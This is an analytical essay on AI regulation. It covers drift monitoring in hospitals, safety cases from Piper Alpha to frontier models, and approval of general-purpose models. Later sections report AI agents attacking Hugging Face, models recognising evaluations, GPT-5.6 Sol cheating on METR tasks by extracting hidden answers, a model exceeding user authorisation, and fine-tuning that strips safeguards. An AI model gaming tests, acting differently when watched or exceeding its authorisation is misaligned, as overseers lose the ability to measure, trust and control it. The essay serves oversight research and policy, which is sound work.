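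If 1% of patients have the disease, finding 70 cases takes about 7,000 patients. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would need 70 days, and one that takes ten a day would need almost two years. By then, the worse program would have missed about seven more patients than the original. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 250 cases, or 25,000 patients. If the decline affects only a group that makes up a tenth of patients, detecting a fall to 80% in that group would take about 70,000 patients overall.

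Hospitals can pool their data to get an answer sooner, but only if they use the same version in similar conditions. Twelve hospitals running the same frozen program could collect 70 cases twelve times as fast as one of them alone. Retraining the program locally can make it better suited to each hospital's patients, but it can also make failures harder to detect, because pooled data may hide one bad copy among eleven good ones.

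All these numbers hold only if the hospital knows who had the disease. With a specificity of 90%, the 14 patients missed by the worse program would be among about 6,250 it had cleared. If doctors do further tests only on the patients it flags, they will find no misses and may conclude that its sensitivity is 100%. To find the misses, the hospital has to follow up the patients the program cleared, some of whom will be diagnosed at another hospital, or test a random sample of them. A rise in false alarms is much easier to spot, because doctors examine the patients the program flags.

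Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. A hospital that applies the same rule to twelve batches of 70 cases has about a 42% chance of investigating an unchanged program at least once. A stricter rule would reduce that chance, but a real decline would take longer to detect.

Quicker signals are available, such as a change in patients' ages or in how many patients the program flags. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that the share of patients for whom Epic's sepsis model raised an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases. The hospitals could see this increase immediately, but they could not tell from the alert rate alone how much of it was error, because postponing routine surgery had also left them with sicker patients.

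Some declines do not appear in the usual accuracy figures either. Clinicians rely on a risk score being calibrated, so that about one in five patients with a score of 20% develops the disease. If every score falls by half, the program still ranks patients in the same order, and a measure of ranking will not change. Chakraborty illustrates this with a simulated year in which the ranking measure stayed at around 0.83 while the average gap between predicted and actual risk rose from 2 to 12 percentage points. The simulation does not show how often this happens. When it does, a hospital that starts treatment above a fixed score would treat too few patients or too many.

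### Britain's plan for learner devices

The MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on rules for medical AI. A year later the commission (2026) published 44 recommendations. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that existing approaches mostly suit products that change little, which a regulator can judge reliably with one assessment.

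The commission's most distinctive proposal is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the developer would have to show that it was safe and worked well in practice before getting fuller authorisation. HTN reports that the early sites could be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. The commission also recommended continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and change control plans that include devices which adapt in use. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes that the FDA already uses such plans.

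Staged authorisation lets developers gain experience of a system in use before they need it for full approval. It also gives the regulator more influence than a full approval with promises attached, because the developer is still seeking full approval. But the small number of cases limits what an early stage can reveal. A hospital that uses a program on 7,000 patients can notice a large fall in sensitivity for a disease that affects 1% of them, but has little chance of noticing a rare fault.

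The choice of early sites could also mislead the regulator. Hospitals that can prove they are ready for AI probably have newer equipment, better records and more staff to check the results. A program that does well there may do worse in hospitals without these advantages, a distribution shift created by the approval process. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring some ordinary hospitals to take part before it grants full authorisation.

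In MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published on 6 October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026, but committed only to exploring possible routes for staged authorisation. The law has not changed yet, and a detailed timetable is due by spring 2027.

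Staged authorisation may also need new legal powers. In the UK, independent approved bodies currently assess most medical devices above the lowest risk class. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) describes a health bill that would allow a future licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself. Later regulations would set out the details.

Monitoring will also need staff and money. Jennifer Dixon heads the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the commission's research. She said in the MHRA's announcement that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI on this scale.

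### Unfinished studies

Drug regulation gives reason to doubt promises to produce evidence after approval. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development Times, Clinical Testing, Postmarket Follow-up, and Safety Risks for the New Drugs Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*, followed the drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do such studies.

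Some of the other studies were probably still on schedule, since a long-term safety study can take more than five years. But doctors were meanwhile prescribing the drugs without the evidence the FDA had thought necessary. A company with a product on sale has little to gain from finishing a study that might count against it, and a developer has just as little reason to look hard for a decline in its own program's performance.

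The regulator can threaten to withdraw the product, but withdrawal becomes harder once patients depend on it. In 1996 the FDA approved midodrine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up, on condition that further studies confirmed its benefit. In 2010 it proposed to withdraw the drug because no company had confirmed the benefit. Patients and doctors protested, and the FDA let midodrine stay on the market. A hospital that has reorganised its X-ray department around an AI program might object just as strongly to the program's withdrawal.

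In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory study be under way before it grants this kind of conditional approval to a drug. A regulator could likewise refuse to authorise an AI device until the first hospitals to use it have a working system for collecting outcomes. An early authorisation could also expire on a fixed date unless the developer supplies the evidence, so that the developer would no longer benefit from delay.

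### Which devices are worth monitoring?

Monitoring every device this way would be very expensive. A hospital with 50 AI programs, each needing 7,000 patients with known outcomes, would have to establish 350,000 outcomes to check them all once. Much of that work would have little value. If a program measures an organ's volume and shows the outline on the scan, a radiologist can see and correct a bad outline. Monitoring a sepsis alarm would be more valuable, because the alarm depends on laboratory methods and staff habits that change often, and a missed case can be fatal.

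There is therefore a good case for reserving the full check for devices whose output is unstable and whose errors do serious harm. If five of the 50 programs meet both conditions, the hospital needs 35,000 outcomes instead of 350,000 and has the resources to establish them properly. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* that regulators should focus more on particular risks, such as a program that treats very similar patients differently, than on whether the developer has frozen the program.

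The main objection is that nobody can be sure beforehand which programs are unstable. The sepsis model's alert rate doubled because of a pandemic, and a program that has been steady for years can fail in the week a hospital replaces its scanners. Hospitals can cheaply track every program's patient mix, equipment and share of cases flagged, and check outcomes when one of these changes sharply. This only partly solves the problem, because it would miss a slow decline that leaves all three unchanged. Even a program that looks stable therefore needs an occasional check against known outcomes if its errors could kill.

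## Can a structured safety argument replace a fixed criterion?

A regulator can apply a fixed criterion, such as a maximum failure rate, only if someone can measure whether a system meets it. An alternative is a safety case, a structured argument by the developer, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The regulator then decides whether the argument is convincing.

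The argument starts from a top claim, such as "this shuttle is acceptably safe on this route". The developer divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and keeps dividing until evidence can support each one directly. The developer also lists the argument's assumptions and its possible defeaters, meaning facts that would undermine it if true. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers did.

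### Piper Alpha and the change of burden

On 6 July 1988, fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. The day shift had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know this and started the pump, and gas leaked out and exploded. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual control to protect divers in the water.

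Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that a government inspector had visited the platform the month before the fire and found little wrong. He called such inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of how the company managed safety. British nuclear and chemical plants already had to submit something like a safety case, and he recommended the same for every offshore installation. Regulations made in 1992 allowed an operator to run a platform only if the safety regulator had accepted its safety case.

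Safety cases changed what a platform operator had to prove. A rule might require a fire pump of a certain capacity, and an operator with such a pump has complied even if the pump is on manual control. In a safety case, the operator has to show that the crew could shelter from a fire long enough to escape. The pump is then only part of the evidence, and the reviewer can ask what happens if it doesn't start. If the reviewer is not persuaded, the operator must improve the platform or the argument. The drawback is that the outcome depends on how much the reviewer knows and how hard they look.

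### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital, at up to 20 km/h, in daylight and dry weather. Its top claim is that the shuttle will injure people no more often than a careful minibus driver would on the same route. With a half-second delay and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 8 metres to stop. A simplified argument about pedestrians might look like this:

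| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle runs only in the approved conditions | Tests of its map and rain sensor | Rain starts between two stops |
| It detects every pedestrian in its path at least 8 metres away | Camera tests with 6,000 pedestrians | People on the route differ from those in the tests |
| It then stops within 8 metres | Braking tests with a full load | Worn brakes or wet leaves |
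| It stops safely if a part fails | Engineers disconnect each part in turn | Two parts fail together |

Writing out the argument helps a reviewer notice what is missing. None of these claims covers a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead. The company could add a claim that the shuttle slows to 10 km/h beside parked vehicles, a speed at which it could stop in about 3 metres.

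The evidence is weakest for the second claim, which depends on a learned component. Detecting all 6,000 pedestrians would show, with 95% confidence, only that the camera system misses fewer than 1 in 2,000. If 400 people cross the shuttle's path each day, the system could still miss about one every five days. And if only 60 of the 6,000 used wheelchairs, the test shows only that the system misses fewer than 1 in 20 wheelchair users, which is a serious gap on a route to a hospital.

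If the camera misses someone, that person may still step aside and avoid injury. The company could also add a laser scanner that stops the shuttle for any solid object, but it would then have to show that the scanner and the camera rarely miss the same person. The safety case shows that the argument depends on this, but it does not provide the evidence.

### AMLAS and UL 4600

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York developed a method for this weak step. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* provides patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. For the shuttle, the company would first define what the camera system must contribute to safety and turn this into measurable requirements. It would then justify its choice of data, how it trained the model and how it tested the finished model. Finally, it would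 show that the model still meets the requirements once installed in the vehicle.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. The process requires 34 pieces of documentation and evidence, which shows how much work is needed to support one line of the shuttle's table. The researchers worked in a simulator, so their conclusion doesn't extend to real streets. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness, and the method covers only components that learn from labelled examples before use. It therefore doesn't cover a shuttle that keeps learning on the road.

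UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 by the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, covers the whole automated vehicle. It requires a safety case but doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Someone independent of the design team must then assess the case. The lists may help developers notice people they hadn't considered, such as wheelchair users, but developers can also answer each item without thinking further.

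### The United Nations rules for automated driving

The United Nations has made the safety case part of vehicle approval. Its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions, under different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

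Regulation 185, one of the new global rules for driverless vehicles, can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, and only in countries that have not opted out. The United Nations (2026) says in a formal notice that it received the text on 28 July and that governments have six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said that the rules would probably take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

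Under the requirements that UN News describes, an authority has several things to check before approving a vehicle:

- The manufacturer has an audited safety management system, meaning procedures and responsibilities for controlling risk throughout the system's life.
- Simulations, track tests and road trials support the manufacturer's claims, and the simulators and other test environments are themselves credible.
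- The safety case shows that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.
- The manufacturer will monitor and report on performance after sale, and each vehicle will record the data needed to do so.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The draft set no single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This approach avoids rewarding a manufacturer that trains its cars to pass a few known manoeuvres.

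The rules still set an outside standard, requiring the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Every safety case needs such a standard, because an argument can show how much risk remains, but someone other than the developer has to decide how much is acceptable. Since nobody records how often competent drivers crash, two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

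Such disagreements matter more when countries recognise one another's approvals, because a manufacturer could apply to whichever authority is easiest to persuade. A guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) for the forum's November session is meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently, including in how they expect a safety case to be organised. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

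### Extending the method to frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have no fixed route or task. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) still recommended safety cases for them, partly because a flexible argument can keep up with changing capabilities and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already write rudimentary cases, but cases for future systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs. They also noted that it is very hard to predict how the models might cause harm, because their workings are opaque and their uses are open-ended.

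In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) described several arguments a developer could make, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, and that it would not try. The argument from inability is the easiest to support, because testers can give the model dangerous tasks and see whether it fails, but it no longer holds once a model succeeds. The developer then has to argue from safeguards or from the model's own behaviour, and those arguments are harder to support if the model can recognise a test and act differently during it.

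OpenAI has proposed applying the method before a model is finished. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review before public release would have come too late to prevent this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

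The proposal calls for evidence on how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well its computing environment contains it, and whether monitors would detect misconduct. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. Developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set levels of recognition that would block training. They should also use versions of the model from the training run to attack its containment and find gaps.

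The last measure is needed because a training run changes the model, whereas a shuttle's parameters can stay fixed while assessors examine it. A sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that contains the model in March may fail to contain the more capable version in April. The developer therefore has to renew the evidence during the run and leave enough margin for improvements between checks.

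Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a proposed review in which another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team must reply. Several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors need enough access to check the argument. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause all affected runs.

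In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. In December its leaders went further and proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would have. Unless an outside body can refuse permission, companies would still be certifying their own models, even if they did so carefully.

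In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called OpenAI's list of precautions a good one to aim for. But he doubted that completing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about relying on lists of risks. He is right that a list of precautions is not yet an argument, because the developer still has to show why those precautions would be enough against a model that may find a way to cause harm that nobody listed.

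### When the conclusion comes first

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over thirty years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left more than 40% of the hazards open without making this clear to its customer. A careful study should have caught the danger of fuel leaking onto a hot pipe, which was the probable cause of the fire.

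Even if nobody lies, a team whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may give little attention to a test that went badly. The pressure is greater if the company has already announced a launch date. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, said the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed its culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

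A second difficulty is deciding how much confidence an argument deserves. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the reviewer should be only about 60% sure that all ten hold. If one mistake would make them all false, the figure could be as high as 95%, and if no two can be false together, it is 50%. The reviewer usually doesn't know which of these cases is closest to the real one, and the 95% is itself a personal judgement.

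*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) found that the techniques it examined could give implausible results. Asking which claim is weakest is therefore more useful than putting one number on the whole safety case. But a regulator still has to approve or reject the system, and without a number it is harder to explain why one case passed and another failed.

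Reviewers may also depend on the developer for money or information. The Nimrod project paid the defence company QinetiQ to act as an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without checking it properly. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

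Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers will at least know about the gap. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised. The assessors also cannot stop a training run. Their findings can persuade or embarrass OpenAI's leaders, who still make the decision.

### Looking for ways the argument could fail

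One remedy is to reward people for finding flaws. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, argued in 2011 that engineers should try to show how a system could be unsafe, because people who set out to prove it safe tend to find what they expect. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes this part of the safety argument itself. It recommends recording every serious doubt, or defeater, alongside the evidence that answers it, so a later reviewer can see which doubts the developer considered and why it dismissed them.

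Such a search can uncover claims that depend on one another. Apollo, for example, will examine claims including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The first claim depends on the second, because a record with no known attempts is much weaker evidence if monitors can't detect the reasoning. A reviewer should therefore examine detection first, for instance by having testers hide known examples of misconduct in the logs and counting how many the monitors find.

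OpenAI's written dissent is a sensible start, but its author works for the company whose run the dissent might delay, and an outside challenger would have less to lose. A regulator could choose the assessors, charge the developer for their work and give them direct access to the system to run their own tests. It could also set the acceptable level of risk before the developer submits its evidence, which would make it harder to adjust the standard to suit the result.

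Developers must also revise the argument when the facts change. Under UL 4600, they should choose measurements that would show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For the shuttle, the company could count how often the camera first detects a pedestrian less than 8 metres away. If the count rises, the second claim has failed, and the company can stop the shuttle before it hurts anyone. For the same reason, Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. Blocked attempts are likely to be more common than successful ones, so they give an earlier warning.

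### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases improve safety. A 2012 review for the Health Foundation, *Using Safety Cases in Industry and Healthcare*, found that the support for them came mainly from the judgement of people who had worked with them, and that there were few measurements of their effect. No accident on a British oil platform since Piper Alpha has killed as many people. But besides adopting safety cases, the industry got a new regulator and had to fit emergency valves to its pipelines, so the improvement can't be credited to safety cases alone.

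Fixed requirements have good records too. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the US Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of detailed requirements, documented evidence and frequent audits. The navy has not lost a submarine certified under it. Airliner software has a similar record under DO-178C. These examples show that safety cases are unnecessary where engineers can write good requirements and check them. They are less relevant to a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write complete requirements for one.

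The Nimrod crash is evidence that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, but Haddon-Cave did not recommend abandoning the method. He thought a properly prepared case would have been the best chance of preventing the crash, and he proposed shorter documents called "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

A regulator could test its own reviewers by giving them sample safety cases with planted errors, such as a shuttle case whose test data include no wheelchair users, and counting how many errors they find. It could give only some of the reviewers a written dissent to see whether that helps. The experiment would show how often reviewers miss the flaws in an argument, though it would not prove that safety cases prevent accidents.

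## Can a general-purpose model be approved for release?

A general-purpose model can do many tasks, most of which its developer did not choose in advance. The same model can translate a contract, tutor a child and search a bank's software for security holes. People who want to control the release of the most capable models often propose licensing them like new medicines. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell examined the conditions that make licensing work for medicines and concluded that the most capable AI models might not yet meet them. Events in 2026 provide new evidence on most of these conditions.

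### The conditions behind drug approval

A general-purpose model is harder for a regulator to define than a drug, whose tablets all contain the same molecule. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, released two products built on one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. A regulator would have to approve the model together with its safeguards and the people allowed to use it, because approving the underlying model alone would not establish which release was safe.

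The regulator must also know which firms to supervise. This condition holds fairly well for the developers of the most capable models, because the cost of training keeps their number small, but not for the many businesses that build products on these models. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such businesses can change a product's risks, for instance by adding or omitting safeguards, but often lack the expertise and access to test the product as thoroughly as the developer could.

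Measuring the harms is more difficult. Drug reviewers know which injuries to look for, while testers of general-purpose models rely heavily on red teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to stress tests of financial institutions, which also cover only the scenarios someone has imagined. The tests run before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

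Developers and governments now concentrate on a few severe harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and can measure some of the abilities involved. Unlike a drug trial, a test of ability can't estimate how often people will get hurt. If a model breaks into a simulated network, that is evidence that it could help a criminal break into a real one. But the number of real break-ins after release also depends on how many criminals use the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

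Drug regulators also know when testing is taking place. A company needs the FDA's permission to begin testing a new drug on people, and the hospitals that run the trials know about them. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing, and choose which results to disclose. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with American banking, where government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. The US government tests AI through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department that depends on developers' cooperation.

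Finally, a regulator must be able to stop firms from releasing products without approval. When the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide. A government can therefore enforce a ban on a model that a domestic company runs on its own servers. It has much less power over a developer abroad. It also has much less power over a model whose parameters anyone can download, because copies will remain on other people's computers after a ban.

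A ban on release can also come too late, because an AI model, unlike an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf, can do harm before it is released. Thieves could copy it, and OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for some earlier steps, such as a large training run.

They think policy might overcome these obstacles to approval. The US drug law of 1906 let the government remove medicines from sale but not refuse them beforehand. Pharmacologists and statisticians spent decades developing the methods that the later approval system relied on.

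### One model becomes many systems

Other companies adapt a general-purpose model mainly by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples, or by surrounding it with software that lets it search the web, run programs and check its own work. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such enhancements and estimated that most of them improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A regulator that tests only the original model may therefore underestimate what people will soon be able to do with it.

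Adaptation can also remove safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, but to a lesser extent. A business could therefore make an approved model less safe without intending to.

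Regulators need a rule for deciding when an adapted model counts as a new product. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold spares thousands of small businesses from duties meant for the largest developers. But training a model on ten examples, as Qi and colleagues did, takes almost no computation, so the rule doesn't cover it.

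A developer that runs a model on its own servers can protect the model's safeguards by checking customers' training data and retesting each adapted version. It can't do either once it has published the model's parameters. A regulator should therefore assume that somebody will remove the safeguards from a published model, and should test it without them.

### Effective for what?

The FDA finds a drug effective for the condition on its label. A general-purpose model has no equivalent specified use, and its performance on one task is weak evidence about its performance on another. A model might draft contracts well but give dangerous advice about insulin, and an average of its scores on those two tasks would be useless to a lawyer or a patient.

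One solution is to approve each use separately, as the FDA does when someone turns a model into a medical device. Each use then has a known population and a measurable benefit. This approach is sensible for uses that already have a regulator, but it can't cover everything people do with a chatbot, and it doesn't stop someone from using the model to attack a power station.

Another approach is to assess only whether the model is safe enough, not how effective it is. Most current proposals do this by concentrating on catastrophic harm. This leaves out the benefits, which regulators usually weigh against risks, as they do when they accept a drug's side effects. If a model slightly raises the chance of a serious cyberattack, a regulator can't decide whether that is acceptable without some idea of what the public gains.

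In cybersecurity, the same ability can be used for good or harm. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software lets the hospital's engineers fix it, but also lets a criminal exploit it if he finds it first. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on who has access and how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find. Releasing Mythos 5 only to selected defenders is like making a drug available only on prescription, because restricting who can use it improves the balance of benefit to harm. A regulator can judge a restricted release more easily than a general one because it can at least identify the users and the task.

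### When a model can recognise or cheat a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records from tests and from real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one random record of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as the more likely test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human baseline was 92%. Those models are now old, and the experiment did not show that they behaved differently when they recognised a test.

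The danger is that a model will behave well only when it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its apparent failure rate is then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised) = 1% × 0.1 = 0.1%

A tester who runs 3,000 trials without a failure would normally claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the model could recognise 90% of the trials as tests, the tester should claim only that the rate is below 1%. If it could recognise all of them, the trials would support no claim. The tester rarely knows what share the model could recognise, and running more trials of the same kind does not help.

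Cheating creates a different problem, as a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon (METR, 2026). This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

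GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
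|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have passed under METR's standard method and failed under the other two. Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model could do for someone who doesn't care how it gets the result. Counting it as success may overstate this, because exploiting a flaw in a test is not the same as doing a month of work. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

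A regulator could at least choose the scoring method before seeing the results, so that nobody could pick the most convenient score. It could also require testers to fix the tasks and rerun them. Neither would be quick, and a more capable model might find new ways to cheat.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable judgement by experienced testers, but a drug regulator would require more than expert opinion based partly on the developer's evidence.

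METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that testers could not determine whether this had happened by examining a model just before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. An approval standard based only on good behaviour in tests could therefore favour models that are better at hiding their misbehaviour.

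The evaluation was less independent than an official inspection would be. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its account before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

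### How release is decided now

Developers set their own thresholds for release. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model has reached either level and whether its safeguards are adequate. That version also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

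Such rules can still lead a company to hold a model back. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a commercial release that no law prevented, which is evidence that companies do not release every model they legally can. But outsiders do not know how reliable the model needed to be, and no authority could have required a company under more financial pressure to make the same decision.

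The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, separate from its rules for high-risk systems. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to provoke failures, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

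Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, it mostly acts after release, when others may already have copied or built on the model. The computation threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run rather than the model's danger, so a smaller, more efficient model with the same abilities as a larger one may fall below it.

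The United States has a voluntary arrangement. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Some news accounts described this as 30 days before public release, but public release may come later.

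The order gives the government no power to refuse a release and states that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The consultancy EY concluded that requiring such clearance would probably take an act of Congress.

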